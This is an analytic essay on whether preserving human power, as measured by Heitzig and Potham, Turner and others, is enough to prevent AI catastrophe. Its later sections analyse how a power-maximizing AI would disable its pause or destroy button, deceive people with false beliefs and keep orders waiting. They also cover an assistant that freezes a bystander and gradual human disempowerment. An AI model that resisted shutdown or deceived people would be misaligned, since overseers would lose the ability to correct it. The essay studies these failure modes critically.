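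Attainable utility and POWER both add up the rewards an agent could collect from its present state onward. Suffering that has ended therefore doesn't affect either measure unless it also damaged somebody's abilities. Ignoring the past is reasonable for a person deciding what to do next, who can't change it, but less reasonable for judging whether an AI did something terrible.

### Whether later good makes up for suffering

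How much this weakens the sufficiency claim depends on whether good can compensate for suffering, which is morally disputed. Classical utilitarians put suffering and happiness on a single scale, so enough good, at any time and for anyone, can outweigh any amount of suffering. Soto's talk of one total fits this view, though he doubts that the good will be large enough. On this view, the sufficiency claim could still hold in a case like Ines's if people who keep their power go on to produce enough good. But suffering that continues also adds up. If an AI's activities subtract 25 a year for as long as people add 20, the total falls by 5 every year.

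Others think compensation works only within a single life. Someone who has a painful operation to walk again both suffers the pain and gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. If he is right, a wonderful civilization in the year 3000 does not compensate a woman who spent her life in pain and died in 2060. The sufficiency claim would then have to hold for each person separately and cover what happens to them as well as what they could have done about it.

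The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld goes further in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), arguing that the duty to relieve suffering is stronger than any duty to promote happiness, and that no number of blissful lives could justify allowing one person's lifelong torture. Magnus Vinding gives extreme suffering a similar priority in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). On views like these, a single case of extreme suffering with options intact would refute the sufficiency claim. Turner's argument that value adds up over time and space doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that good things elsewhere can compensate for the suffering.

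Views on which no amount of pleasure could outweigh agony have trouble with risk. People drive to restaurants even though every trip carries a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. If these views are right, it is hard to see what would justify the trip. A defender can say that the priority applies only to likely suffering, but then has to explain why it is acceptable for a billion people each to face a small chance of agony when at least one of them will almost certainly suffer it.

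If only suffering mattered, the argument would change completely. Keeping people in power would itself be a harm, since they would use their power to have children, some of whom would suffer. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that, on this view, a ruler with a painless way of killing everyone would have a duty to use it. He meant this as a reason to reject the view, and a person can reject it and still give extreme suffering a very high priority, for example by also holding that killing is wrong.

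The claim that preserving human power is enough to rule out AI catastrophe is therefore easiest to defend if later good can make up for any harm, but even people who believe this need evidence that later good will do so.

### Freedom and well-being

The capability approach, which inspired the measure that gives Ines her 4 bits, also offers a way to describe what is wrong with her situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains Amartya Sen's distinction between a functioning, which is something a person achieves, such as riding a bicycle, and a capability, such as being able to ride one. A functioning can be any state of being, so being free of pain is one too.

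On this approach, Ines loses a very important capability when her tablets disappear, because her well-being depends heavily on them. The choice of a door color doesn't replace it, since that choice hardly affects how well her life goes. But someone has to compare the two capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls combining different capabilities into one overall assessment a crucial challenge. A goal-agnostic measure solves this problem by treating all goals alike.

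Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever aims she thinks important, and holds that neither perspective "can subsume the other." A doctor who volunteers in a war zone may succeed in everything she set out to do and come home exhausted and ill. For both well-being and agency, one can ask what a person was free to achieve and what she actually achieved, so there are four things to assess.

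Suppose Ines cares most about running a village school and manages to run it despite the pain. The table applies Sen's distinctions to the two ways the AI could leave her with 4 bits.

| | The AI takes the tablets and offers the door | The AI persuades her to stop taking them |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being she is free to have | Much lower | Unchanged |
| Well-being she actually has | Much lower | Much lower |
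| Freedom to pursue the school | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Success with the school | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Bits of power | 4 | 4 |

A better measure, which gave more weight to options that matter for well-being, would detect the missing tablets. It still wouldn't detect the persuasion, because she is still free to live without pain. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham call the ability to pursue diverse goals "essential for wellbeing." That is probably true, but people can have this ability and still be miserable, just as they can with plenty of clean water.

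We can overstate the importance of freedom even for people who have it. Pettit (2001) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's criticism that Sen has an "athletic" image of the person, on which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most parts of it. Cohen thought this overestimates how much freedom and activity contribute to well-being, since people can also do well because somebody looks after them. Pettit thinks the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. Whether or not it is fair to Sen, it applies to any claim that preserving people's power is enough to protect them. Morphine helps a dying patient even if she doesn't choose it, and a baby is better off without colic even though it can't yet choose anything.

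### Beings whose power isn't in the measure

The victims so far have been people, whose power the AI is supposed to protect. A measure of human power doesn't count other beings at all. Farmers raise tens of billions of animals a year in factory farms. If an AI managing a country's egg production moved the hens into cages half the size and the price of eggs fell, people would have a little more money and so slightly more power. The AI would easily pass the test, even though the hens would suffer more.

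Animals do affect the measure indirectly, because its goals include any condition a person might want, such as "every hen lives outdoors." An AI that made it impossible to close the farms would therefore count as removing a human option. But the measure depends on people's ability to help the hens, so the hens' suffering doesn't change it as long as people could still help.

An obvious repair is to count the power of animals too. Turner's definition of an objective catastrophe already includes trout, and a caged hen has few options, so the measure would reflect her confinement. But combining animals and people in one total can hide large human losses. Heitzig and Potham give each person with I bits of power a penalty of 2^(−I), if their parameter for inequality is set to one. They add up the penalties and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum, so people with little power have the largest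 effect on the total. Suppose there are 8 billion people with 10 bits each and 20 billion chickens with 1 bit each. The chickens then account for more than 99.9% of the penalties. Every person on Earth could fall from 10 bits to 5, and a gain of less than 0.04 bits per chicken would make up for it. Designers could avoid this by protecting people and animals separately, but they would then have to decide what to do when the two guarantees conflict, as they would most of the time on farms.

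Wild animals raise a harder problem, because many of them starve, freeze or get eaten, yet most people think nature should be preserved. If people used AI to settle other planets and filled them with forests and wildlife, they would have far more options, but they might also spread hunger and disease to places where nothing had ever suffered.

### Minds that run on computers

A digital mind is a conscious mind that runs on a computer, such as a detailed simulation of a human brain. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If they are, they could far outnumber people, since programs are easy to copy. An AI might simulate conscious beings to predict how people will behave, or threaten to torment them to win a dispute with another AI. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) discusses the danger that future technology will produce suffering on a scale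 far beyond anything on Earth so far. Such suffering could occur without taking any options away from humans.

Suffering in a computer program would also be hard to detect. People can judge an animal's pain partly by its behavior and partly by how closely it is related to them. Neither method works well for a program, especially one that has learned from human writing how people describe pain. But if people gave rights to programs that feel nothing, they might find it harder to switch off a dangerous AI, and would lose some of the power that the guarantee was supposed to protect.

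Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that in very large settings their approach is likely to run into problems with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human. For example, if a person simulated from a human brain doesn't count, an AI can do anything to her without affecting their measure of human power, but if she does count, the AI can change the measure by copying her or deleting the copies.

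### People who don't exist yet

Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Using the measure requires some answer to this question because it adds up one penalty for each person who exists. One person with 3 bits of power gives a total of 3 bits. Two such people have a combined penalty of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which gives a total of 2 bits, and eight give a total of zero. Every additional person with limited power therefore lowers the total, however good her life is. An AI ordered never to let the total fall would have a reason to prevent births.

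Deaths are no easier to handle. If people drop out of the sum when they die, the death of one of the two people raises the total from 2 bits to 3. If they stay in it with zero bits, the same death lowers the total to about −0.17. Since everyone dies eventually, the total would then keep falling whatever the AI does. Averaging the penalties would remove the reason to prevent births, but an AI could then make up for taking power from people alive today by creating new people with more power.

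Even with a sensible rule for numbers, the measure can easily miss harm to future people. Its long-term version covers later times but gives them less weight. If each year counts for 0.99 times as much as the year before, the power of people living 500 years from now has less than 1% of the weight of power today. An AI could bury waste that will poison the groundwater in 2526 and barely change the result.

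Choosing a baseline also raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are born. Suppose that an AI redesigns a country's cities and transport, and that a century later its inhabitants all have a painful lung disease. Had the AI done nothing, other people would have been born instead, so there is no answer to how much power any of these inhabitants would have had. A guarantee that compares each person with her own baseline therefore doesn't cover them. Designers could instead compare the people alive a century later with the people who would have been alive had the AI done nothing. This seems to be the better rule, but it wouldn't guarantee anything to any particular person.

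### Whether people would notice and stop it

Defenders of the sufficiency claim can again answer that people who keep their power could stop all of this by closing the farms, shutting down the simulations and cleaning up the groundwater. There is some precedent for this. The European Union, for example, banned conventional battery cages for laying hens from 2012, after people had campaigned for years on the hens' behalf.

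The same history shows how slowly this can work. People have had the power to end factory farming for as long as it has existed, and they still raise more animals that way than there are human beings. It is an obvious candidate for one of the ongoing moral catastrophes in MacAskill's series. Factory farming is evidence about what people do with their power when the victims can't vote, complain or fight back, though it isn't a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because an AI didn't start it.

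A person who is suffering and has the power to stop it has a strong motive to do so. With animals, digital minds and future generations, the power belongs to people who don't feel the pain. Those people will act only if they notice the suffering, believe that it matters and care enough to give something up.

*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series from the research organization Forethought, examines whether people in the future will be motivated to do what is best. It describes Alice, who wants to perform a particular act because she thinks it is best, but who would change her behavior if she learned that something else was better. Evidence about hens' welfare should be enough to change what people buy if most buyers of cheap eggs are like Alice, but it will make little difference if they mainly want cheap eggs. The essay rejects two arguments for optimism, one based on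 how much people already agree about morality and the other on the moral progress they have made so far.

The defender only needs people to agree about the worst suffering, which seems easier than agreeing about everything. Most people already object to cruelty to animals when they see it, but suffering is often hard to see, since most farms are closed to visitors and a simulation gives no outward sign of what is happening inside it. A measure of human power that takes ignorance into account would give an AI some reason not to hide the suffering, because people who don't know about it are less likely to succeed in stopping it if they try. But an AI that only has to avoid lowering human power doesn't have to tell people about suffering they don't already know about.

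## Does power preserved for one person, or by one AI, add up to power preserved for all?

A guarantee of human power can leave out people as well as animals and digital minds, because an AI assistant usually works for one person and its designers may promise to protect only that person's power. Suppose a manager's assistant keeps her calendar flexible by reserving the best meeting rooms weeks in advance. She can now hold a meeting at almost any time, while her colleagues struggle to find a room. The assistant has protected her power as promised, but her colleagues, who never agreed to this, have less power than before. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce the term "bystander disempowerment".

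### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang's group measures power with a variant of empowerment, based on the influence people have when they act as they normally do and not on the most they could have. The researchers add this up over a whole episode, giving later moments less weight, and call the bystander's total J_B. Bystander disempowerment is then

D_B = J_B(reference policy) − J_B(learned policy)

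Both terms assume the same user and the same bystander, and only the assistant's policy differs. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero. This can happen even if the bystander can still reach the same places. For example, a bystander who can leave a room only when the assistant happens to open the door has lost influence, even though they can still reach the exit.

The main theorem gives a condition under which the bystander loses power overall. An action is a tradeoff if, compared with the reference policy, it increases the user's present and future empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how many more tradeoffs the learned assistant makes than the reference assistant would, with later ones counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the learned assistant does differently. The condition is that η × δ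 is greater than ε. For example, if the assistant makes 10 extra tradeoffs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits, and its other changes restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least half a bit. The result is nearly trivial, since it amounts to the claim that people end up worse off when their losses exceed their gains.

To find out how often that happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal square, score a point for reaching it and then get a new goal square. The assistant can move boxes to clear their paths or block them. The researchers trained it either to maximize the user's empowerment, without knowing the user's goal, or to infer that goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective took the bystander into account.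 They generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability, and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers and serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
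| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. When the assistant that maximized empowerment could move any box, not just adjacent ones, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. The researchers suggest that an assistant with more ways to help is less likely to pick one that obstructs the bystander. The ability to freeze the bystander mattered most for the assistant that served an inferred goal. It froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, perhaps because it treated these movements as noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for them.

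These results depend on what the assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner. An assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander. It would not count as doing so if it were compared with an assistant that did nothing, because the bystander would have stayed trapped in that case too.

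The simulations used the same layouts for both objectives, so they show that the assistant's objective causes some of the harm, even without hostile intent. They can't show how often this would happen in an office or a hospital. Three agents on 25 squares can hardly avoid one another, and the program that generated the layouts put boxes beside the user so that the assistant would have something to do. The bystander also never learns from experience, whereas the manager's colleagues would complain or start booking rooms earlier themselves.

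An obvious remedy is to train the assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts in which each agent had to collect a key before its goal counted. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly fewer. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

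### The same total in fewer hands

A sum can also stay the same while power moves from many people to a few. Suppose a village has eleven inhabitants with 10 bits of power each, or 110 bits in total. An AI takes one bit from each of ten villagers, which halves the number of goals each can reach, and gives the eleventh ten more bits, which multiplies the number she can reach by 1,024. The total is still 110 bits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates humanity's effective agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that such a score also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

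The formula that Heitzig and Potham use to combine individual power is meant to prevent this:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person with I bits of power adds a penalty of 2^(−ξI) to the sum. The earlier examples set ξ to one, and higher values favor the least powerful more strongly. Even with ξ at one, the village's P falls from about 6.5 bits to 5.7, so an AI that had to preserve P couldn't make the change.

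The formula follows from axioms, most of which also appear in economic theories of welfare. For instance, everyone counts alike, and adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. The crucial step requires one of two further axioms. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. The second is that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them.

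Heitzig and Potham derive a corollary about a person's last yes-or-no choice. Suppose Ann and Bea have one bit each and ξ is one. Their penalties are 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If an AI takes Ann's last choice away, her penalty alone is 1, and Bea's is always above zero, so P falls however powerful Bea becomes. In general, gains to k other people who start with one bit each can't make up for Ann's loss if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

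With ξ at one, the rule protects Ann against gains to one other person. If there are two others, the AI can make up for her loss by giving each of them more than two bits. With ξ at two, she is protected against gains to three people, and with ξ at ten, against gains to 1,023. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that so much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it with the idea that individuals have certain minimal rights.

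In a large population, however, it isn't extreme enough to protect everyone. If ξ is one and 8 billion other people have 10 bits each, an AI can make up for taking Ann's last choice by giving each of them about a ten-millionth of a bit. To rule this out even if the others had only one bit each, designers would have to raise ξ to about 33. But then P would depend mostly on the least powerful person. An AI could raise one person from zero bits to a tenth of a bit, cut everyone else on Earth from 10 bits to 1.01, and still increase P. No value of ξ guarantees each person's power. Because everyone counts alike, the AI could also swap the positions of a woman with 10 bits and a neighbor with one without changing P.

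Choosing ξ is therefore a moral decision, and so is choosing the other parameters of the full long-term measure.

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value | What designers have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| γ for people | Distant goals count nearly as much as quick ones | How much it matters if people have to wait |
| ζ | Dependable goals count for more than uncertain ones | How much variety to give up for reliability |
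| ξ | The least powerful people count for more | How much others may lose for their sake |
| γ for the AI | Future power counts nearly as much as present power | How much to protect later generations |
| η | Steady power is better than power that rises and falls | Whether good years can make up for bad ones |
| ρ | Predictable futures are better than gambles | How much risk to take with people's power |

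The measure also can't properly reflect a loss of collective power, whatever parameters are chosen, because it assesses people one at a time. Suppose a million and one citizens choose between two candidates. Even if everyone else votes at random, one person's vote decides the result only about once in 1,250 elections. If an AI replaced the election with a coin toss, each citizen would lose only about 0.002 bits (with ζ at 2 and the two results as the only goals), and a small convenience could make up for that. But citizens who could have elected a candidate by agreeing on her would no longer have any influence on the result. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure the power of groups instead, though their formula doesn't do so.

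### A hundred small losses

The discussion so far, like Turner's conjecture, covers only one AI and leaves out the structural risks of many systems acting at once. Suppose a law allows each new AI system to remove at most 1% of the power people have when it arrives. One such system does little harm. But if each removes the full 1%, people have 0.99^100, or about 37%, of their original power after a hundred systems, and about 5% after three hundred.

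How bad this is depends on what the 1% refers to. Someone who starts with 1,024 attainable goals, or 10 bits, still has about 375 goals if each of the hundred systems removes 1% of her remaining goals. If each removes 1% of her remaining bits, she has about 13 goals. Both figures assume that nobody restores any of her power.

Whether forbidding any loss of power solves the problem depends on the baseline used to measure loss. Suppose two AI systems each put a lock on the only gate out of a town. Either lock alone would keep the gate shut, so the townspeople would be trapped even if one system had done nothing. Compared with its own inaction, neither system has reduced their power, even though they can't get out.

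Small effects can also accumulate within one person's dealings with one AI. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can reduce human agency while doing what people want and seeking no power for itself. They use "agency" to mean having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the means to achieve them. They expect capable systems to drift from solving people's problems toward leading people to want simpler things, because that is an easier way to satisfy their intentions.

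In the first of their very simple simulations, an AI watches a person choose among four options that pay equally well on average, though some pay a little every time and others pay a lot occasionally. The AI doesn't influence the person, but it still tends to rate one option above the rest at any given moment, because some have recently paid out more than usual. In a later simulation, random events change how much the person values each option, and over 10,000 steps the person keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks the person values most, and each recommendation makes that option slightly more valuable to the person. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as the random events, but one option gradually crowds out the others because the recommendations reinforce one another, while the random events push in all directions.

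This result depends heavily on the assumption that recommendations change what people value. The options remain available throughout, but the person stops choosing them, much as Ruth stopped wanting to be a nurse. A goal-agnostic measure would show no loss of power, so the simulation is better evidence about value change than about lost power. But Mitelut and colleagues also worry that an AI would remove real options, since a simpler world is easier to manage. They illustrate this with a mouse in a small grid, where a superhuman AI removes the dangerous square and then others, until the mouse has only what it needs to survive.

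### Losing power without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity as a whole could lose power even if no AI tries to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. That dependence means they eventually break down if they don't meet people's basic needs. If AI does the work and the thinking, the dependence disappears and people become less able to steer these systems.

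In the United States, labor receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work businesses need. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, those wages disappear. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind firms that don't, so even a manager who dislikes the change has a reason to go along with it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today because of investments or government payments, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

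Governments could change in a similar way. A state that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that taxes their wages. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI, compares such states to those that live on oil income, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics, so the two countries are a closer match for relative disempowerment.

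Until now, cultures that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves have tended to die out. Once AI does the work, harmful ideas can spread much further. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole process starts with culture, because people govern everything else by the values they get from it. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but the only work it cites for this is from 2014, and researchers still disagree about how large these effects are.

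These changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence voters and legislators, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect workers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the process could begin before AI replaces anyone. People who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, and if they let the assistant make their value judgments, less and less of the economy's output will reflect human values.

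A guarantee that each AI preserves human power would do little to prevent people from gradually losing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. Suppose an accounting system replaces a clerk whom a competitor's system would otherwise have replaced. Compared with its own inaction, the system has taken nothing from the clerk. Every system can pass this test while people lose their power.

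Kulveit's scenario and Yang's bystander case don't refute the sufficiency claim, because people lose power in both and the claim is about what happens if human power stays intact. They are still problems for anyone trying to preserve human power by certifying one AI, or protecting one user, at a time. The village where one woman gains what ten others lose is different, because the total stays the same. To exclude that case, a defender of the claim has to define human power as each person's power rather than the sum.

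### Would everyone lose?

The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. The author accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition among easily copied systems could keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. People with money would still decide which culture sells. The leaders of the main AI companies and the most powerful states would be few enough to coordinate, and their AI systems, if truthful, would warn them about what was coming. The author guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

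In a separate post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one of the paper's authors restates its central claim that civilization serves people mostly because they are so useful to it. Applied to the objection about capital, this means ownership isn't a separate source of safety, because shareholders keep their dividends only as long as courts and governments enforce their rights, and those institutions may also stop needing shareholders. The critic's own notes include a version in which everyone loses, as many companies compete to sell slightly misaligned AI, customers adopt beliefs that justify using it, and the people who insist on keeping control become a shrinking minority.

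This disagreement matters less for a guarantee of human power than it might seem. If a few thousand owners keep their power and 8 billion other people lose theirs, the guarantee has still failed almost everyone.

Other critics question the argument's assumptions. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument depends on how well society serves people today, so a mistake about this would affect everything that follows. If many people already have little influence, AI has less to take from them, and the institutions that are supposed to correct the problem may be weaker than Kulveit's group assumes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted AI progress for granted.

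The critic also disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss. If an AI is well aligned and more competent than its owner, letting it decide may give the owner more control over what happens. Measures of power based on what people would succeed in doing support this, since someone with a reliable adviser achieves more of her goals. But the owner keeps that control only as long as the AI keeps serving her, and she needs some way to tell if it stops.

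According to the notes, a slow process also gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI to help them. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, so even a large gradual decline could be reversible. However, people may lose those means as they lose their influence. Workers can strike today because their employers need them, but once AI has taken over their jobs, a strike would put no pressure on their employers.

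## Could protecting people's power itself harm them?

Designers could make human power an AI's goal, not just a limit on some other task. An AI that tried to maximize people's power would counteract a slow loss of human influence instead of only avoiding adding to it. But it would also have a reason to interfere whenever people wanted to use up their power or give it away.

### The case for making human power the goal

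In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that an AI can be safe by empowering people, without a detailed model of human values. Whatever people want in the long run, they can get more of it if they are healthy, rich and well informed. Power is just as useful to an AI, so Cannell thinks the main difference between a dangerous AI and a helpful one could be whose power it increases.

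Cannell argues that as the discount rate approaches one, so that distant rewards count nearly as much as present ones, the best plan for increasing a person's power becomes roughly the best plan for making her future good by her own values. A teenager who will become a composer and one who will become a farmer both need health, education and savings, so an AI can help either of them without knowing which she is. Power would also stay useful as her values changed, while a model of those values would go out of date. Cannell infers the limit from theorems about power-seeking and doesn't prove it himself.

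In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid. A person wants to reach a green square behind a locked door that she can't open. The robot has no information about her goal and treats every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside to let her through. Unlocking the door lets her reach new squares, and standing in the doorway would block them again. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to help without guessing anyone's goal. It doesn't test what happens when someone wants to give options up, because the open door has no downside for her.

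Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to assist programmers on a similar principle. Coding assistants often write too much. They finish the obvious line and then carry on past the point where the programmer has a decision to make. While she is typing something anyone could predict, her keystrokes have little influence on how the program turns out. The researchers therefore trained assistants to write the predictable part and stop. For each training example, they chose the longest continuation that satisfied

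probability of the continuation > 2^(−η)

A language model estimates the probability, and the researchers set the threshold η. At η = 0.32, the continuation must be at least 80% likely. If the next four words had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the first three together would be 92% likely and all four only 55%, so the assistant would learn to stop after three.

The researchers tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. On average, the simulated programmer's success rate was 192% higher than with a conventionally trained assistant. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, each of whom worked for 15 minutes with the new assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the new one. Participants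 accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, and deleted an average of 9.56 characters after accepting one, compared with 12.91. The new assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long.

These results are good evidence that programmers like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a general goal. The comparison assistant had no extra training, so the human study can't separate the benefit of stopping at decisions from the benefit of training on code. The method also looks only one step ahead and uses a rough upper limit on empowerment, and Ellis and colleagues leave more general coding tasks to future work. An assistant that finishes a line of code has no reason to stop anyone from taking a risk or making a promise, but an AI that plans for a person's power over decades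 might.

### What a power-maximizing AI would do

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out how an AI would behave if it pursued their measure of long-term human power. Some of this behavior is plainly welcome, such as making binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what the AI will do. They prove this for a toy model with one person, along with results about off switches, confirmations and the number of options to offer. Their other predictions, including those about deception and dangerous tools, are hypotheses that they don't formally analyze.

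In the model of off switches, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. A working button gives the person one more yes-or-no choice, worth one bit. But she has y bits of power while the AI is helping her and only x bits while it isn't. When both numbers are large, the AI leaves the pause button working if

p × γ × (y − x) < 1

Here p is the chance that she has the AI paused at any given step, and γ is the AI's discount rate. In the numerical example, the AI's help raises her power from 90 bits to 100. The AI leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1 in 11. Destroying the AI would end its help permanently, so the AI disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it.

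The AI is therefore most likely to disable an off switch when people are most likely to use it. A more helpful AI also has a stronger reason to disable the switch, because people lose more when the AI stops. Cannell argued that an AI that truly aimed to empower people would give them power over itself, but in this model that power is only one of people's many options, and using it removes the others.

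The threshold of 1 in 11 may be too high. The calculation in Heitzig and Potham's appendix uses a penalty for low power that rises gently as bits are lost, but under their measure the penalty doubles with every lost bit if the inequality parameters are set to one. With the doubling penalty, the AI in the same example would disable the pause button if p were above about 1 in 1,000. However, the proof assumes that the AI always takes the highest-scoring action, and the softer version they recommend would sometimes leave a button working.

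Another result explains why the AI would ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose it commits to obeying once a person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If her answers don't match, she starts again. She makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and her own discount rate is γ. Her capability, meaning the discounted probability that she gets what she wants, is then

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

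With a 10% error rate and a patient person (γ = 0.99), C is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best k is two (one order and one confirmation). If the person is impatient (γ = 0.8), the AI should obey at once, because asking for a confirmation would lower C from 0.72 to 0.59.

Well-designed programs already do this before deleting a file. But the AI also has a more troubling reason to delay. An irreversible act ends a person's ability to change her mind, so delaying it preserves that ability longer. The proof excludes this motive by assuming that the AI gives no weight to future power. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to obey eventually, since otherwise the person never really had the choice, but they argue this only informally for an AI that does care about future power. In the destroy button case, such an AI prefers to take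 the choice away.

The AI would also limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. In the toy model, the best number is roughly

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants and ζ is the exponent in the power formula. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the AI would offer 19 options. She would get the one she wanted 53% of the time, compared with 17% if it offered 100. This helps her on average, but it doesn't help someone whose goal was the twentieth option.

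The prediction about false beliefs applies when people do badly because they understand each other correctly. Suppose everyone in a fishing village takes too many fish, knowing that nobody will punish them. If an AI persuaded each fisher that the others would cut the nets of anyone who took too much, they would all hold back and the fish would recover. The lie would give every fisher more power in the long run. The measure rewards such deception whenever true beliefs would leave people less able to achieve their goals.

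Because an injury can reduce a person's power, the AI would help a climber plan a solo ascent only if it predicted that she would very probably return unharmed. Her love of climbing affects the measure only through what it lets her achieve. The AI would be even less likely to give someone the means to harm others, because the measure penalizes inequality between people.

Heitzig and Potham think it isn't clear whether it would be undesirable for the AI to deceive people or refuse to be switched off, since it would do these things only when they increase its measure of total human power. This defense depends on how good the measure is. A fisher who found out about the lie could reasonably object to it even if their net was full. The defense is weakest for the off switch, which people need most when the AI's model is wrong. If the AI overestimates how much it helps people, it will also overestimate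 how much they would lose by switching it off.

### Lives that use up options

Many ordinary decisions, like the destroy button, count as options until someone takes them and then permanently close off others. Suppose Clara could reliably live any of 32 kinds of life, which gives her 5 bits of power. A convent then opens nearby where she could take lifelong vows. The new option raises her power by about 0.04 bits, but taking the vows would leave her with only four kinds of life, or 2 bits. An AI that maximized her expected power would favor closing the convent if the chance that she would join were more than about 1.5%.

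Having children has a similar effect, leaving parents with less time, money and sleep for years. Cannell acknowledges that an AI empowering only a few particular people might try to end reproduction, though he expects this tendency to weaken if the AI serves humanity more broadly. The child's own power would then count too, but whether it increased the total would depend on how the measure treats new people.

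Enjoying something now can also use up power. If Clara spends $100 on dinner instead of investing it at 5% a year, she gives up about $265 in 20 years, or $1,147 in 50. An AI that maximized her long-term power would have her save the money, and in 20 years it would have her keep saving for the same reason. Cannell conceded in the comments that an AI optimizing purely for empowerment "would always choose long term empowerment over any short term gain."

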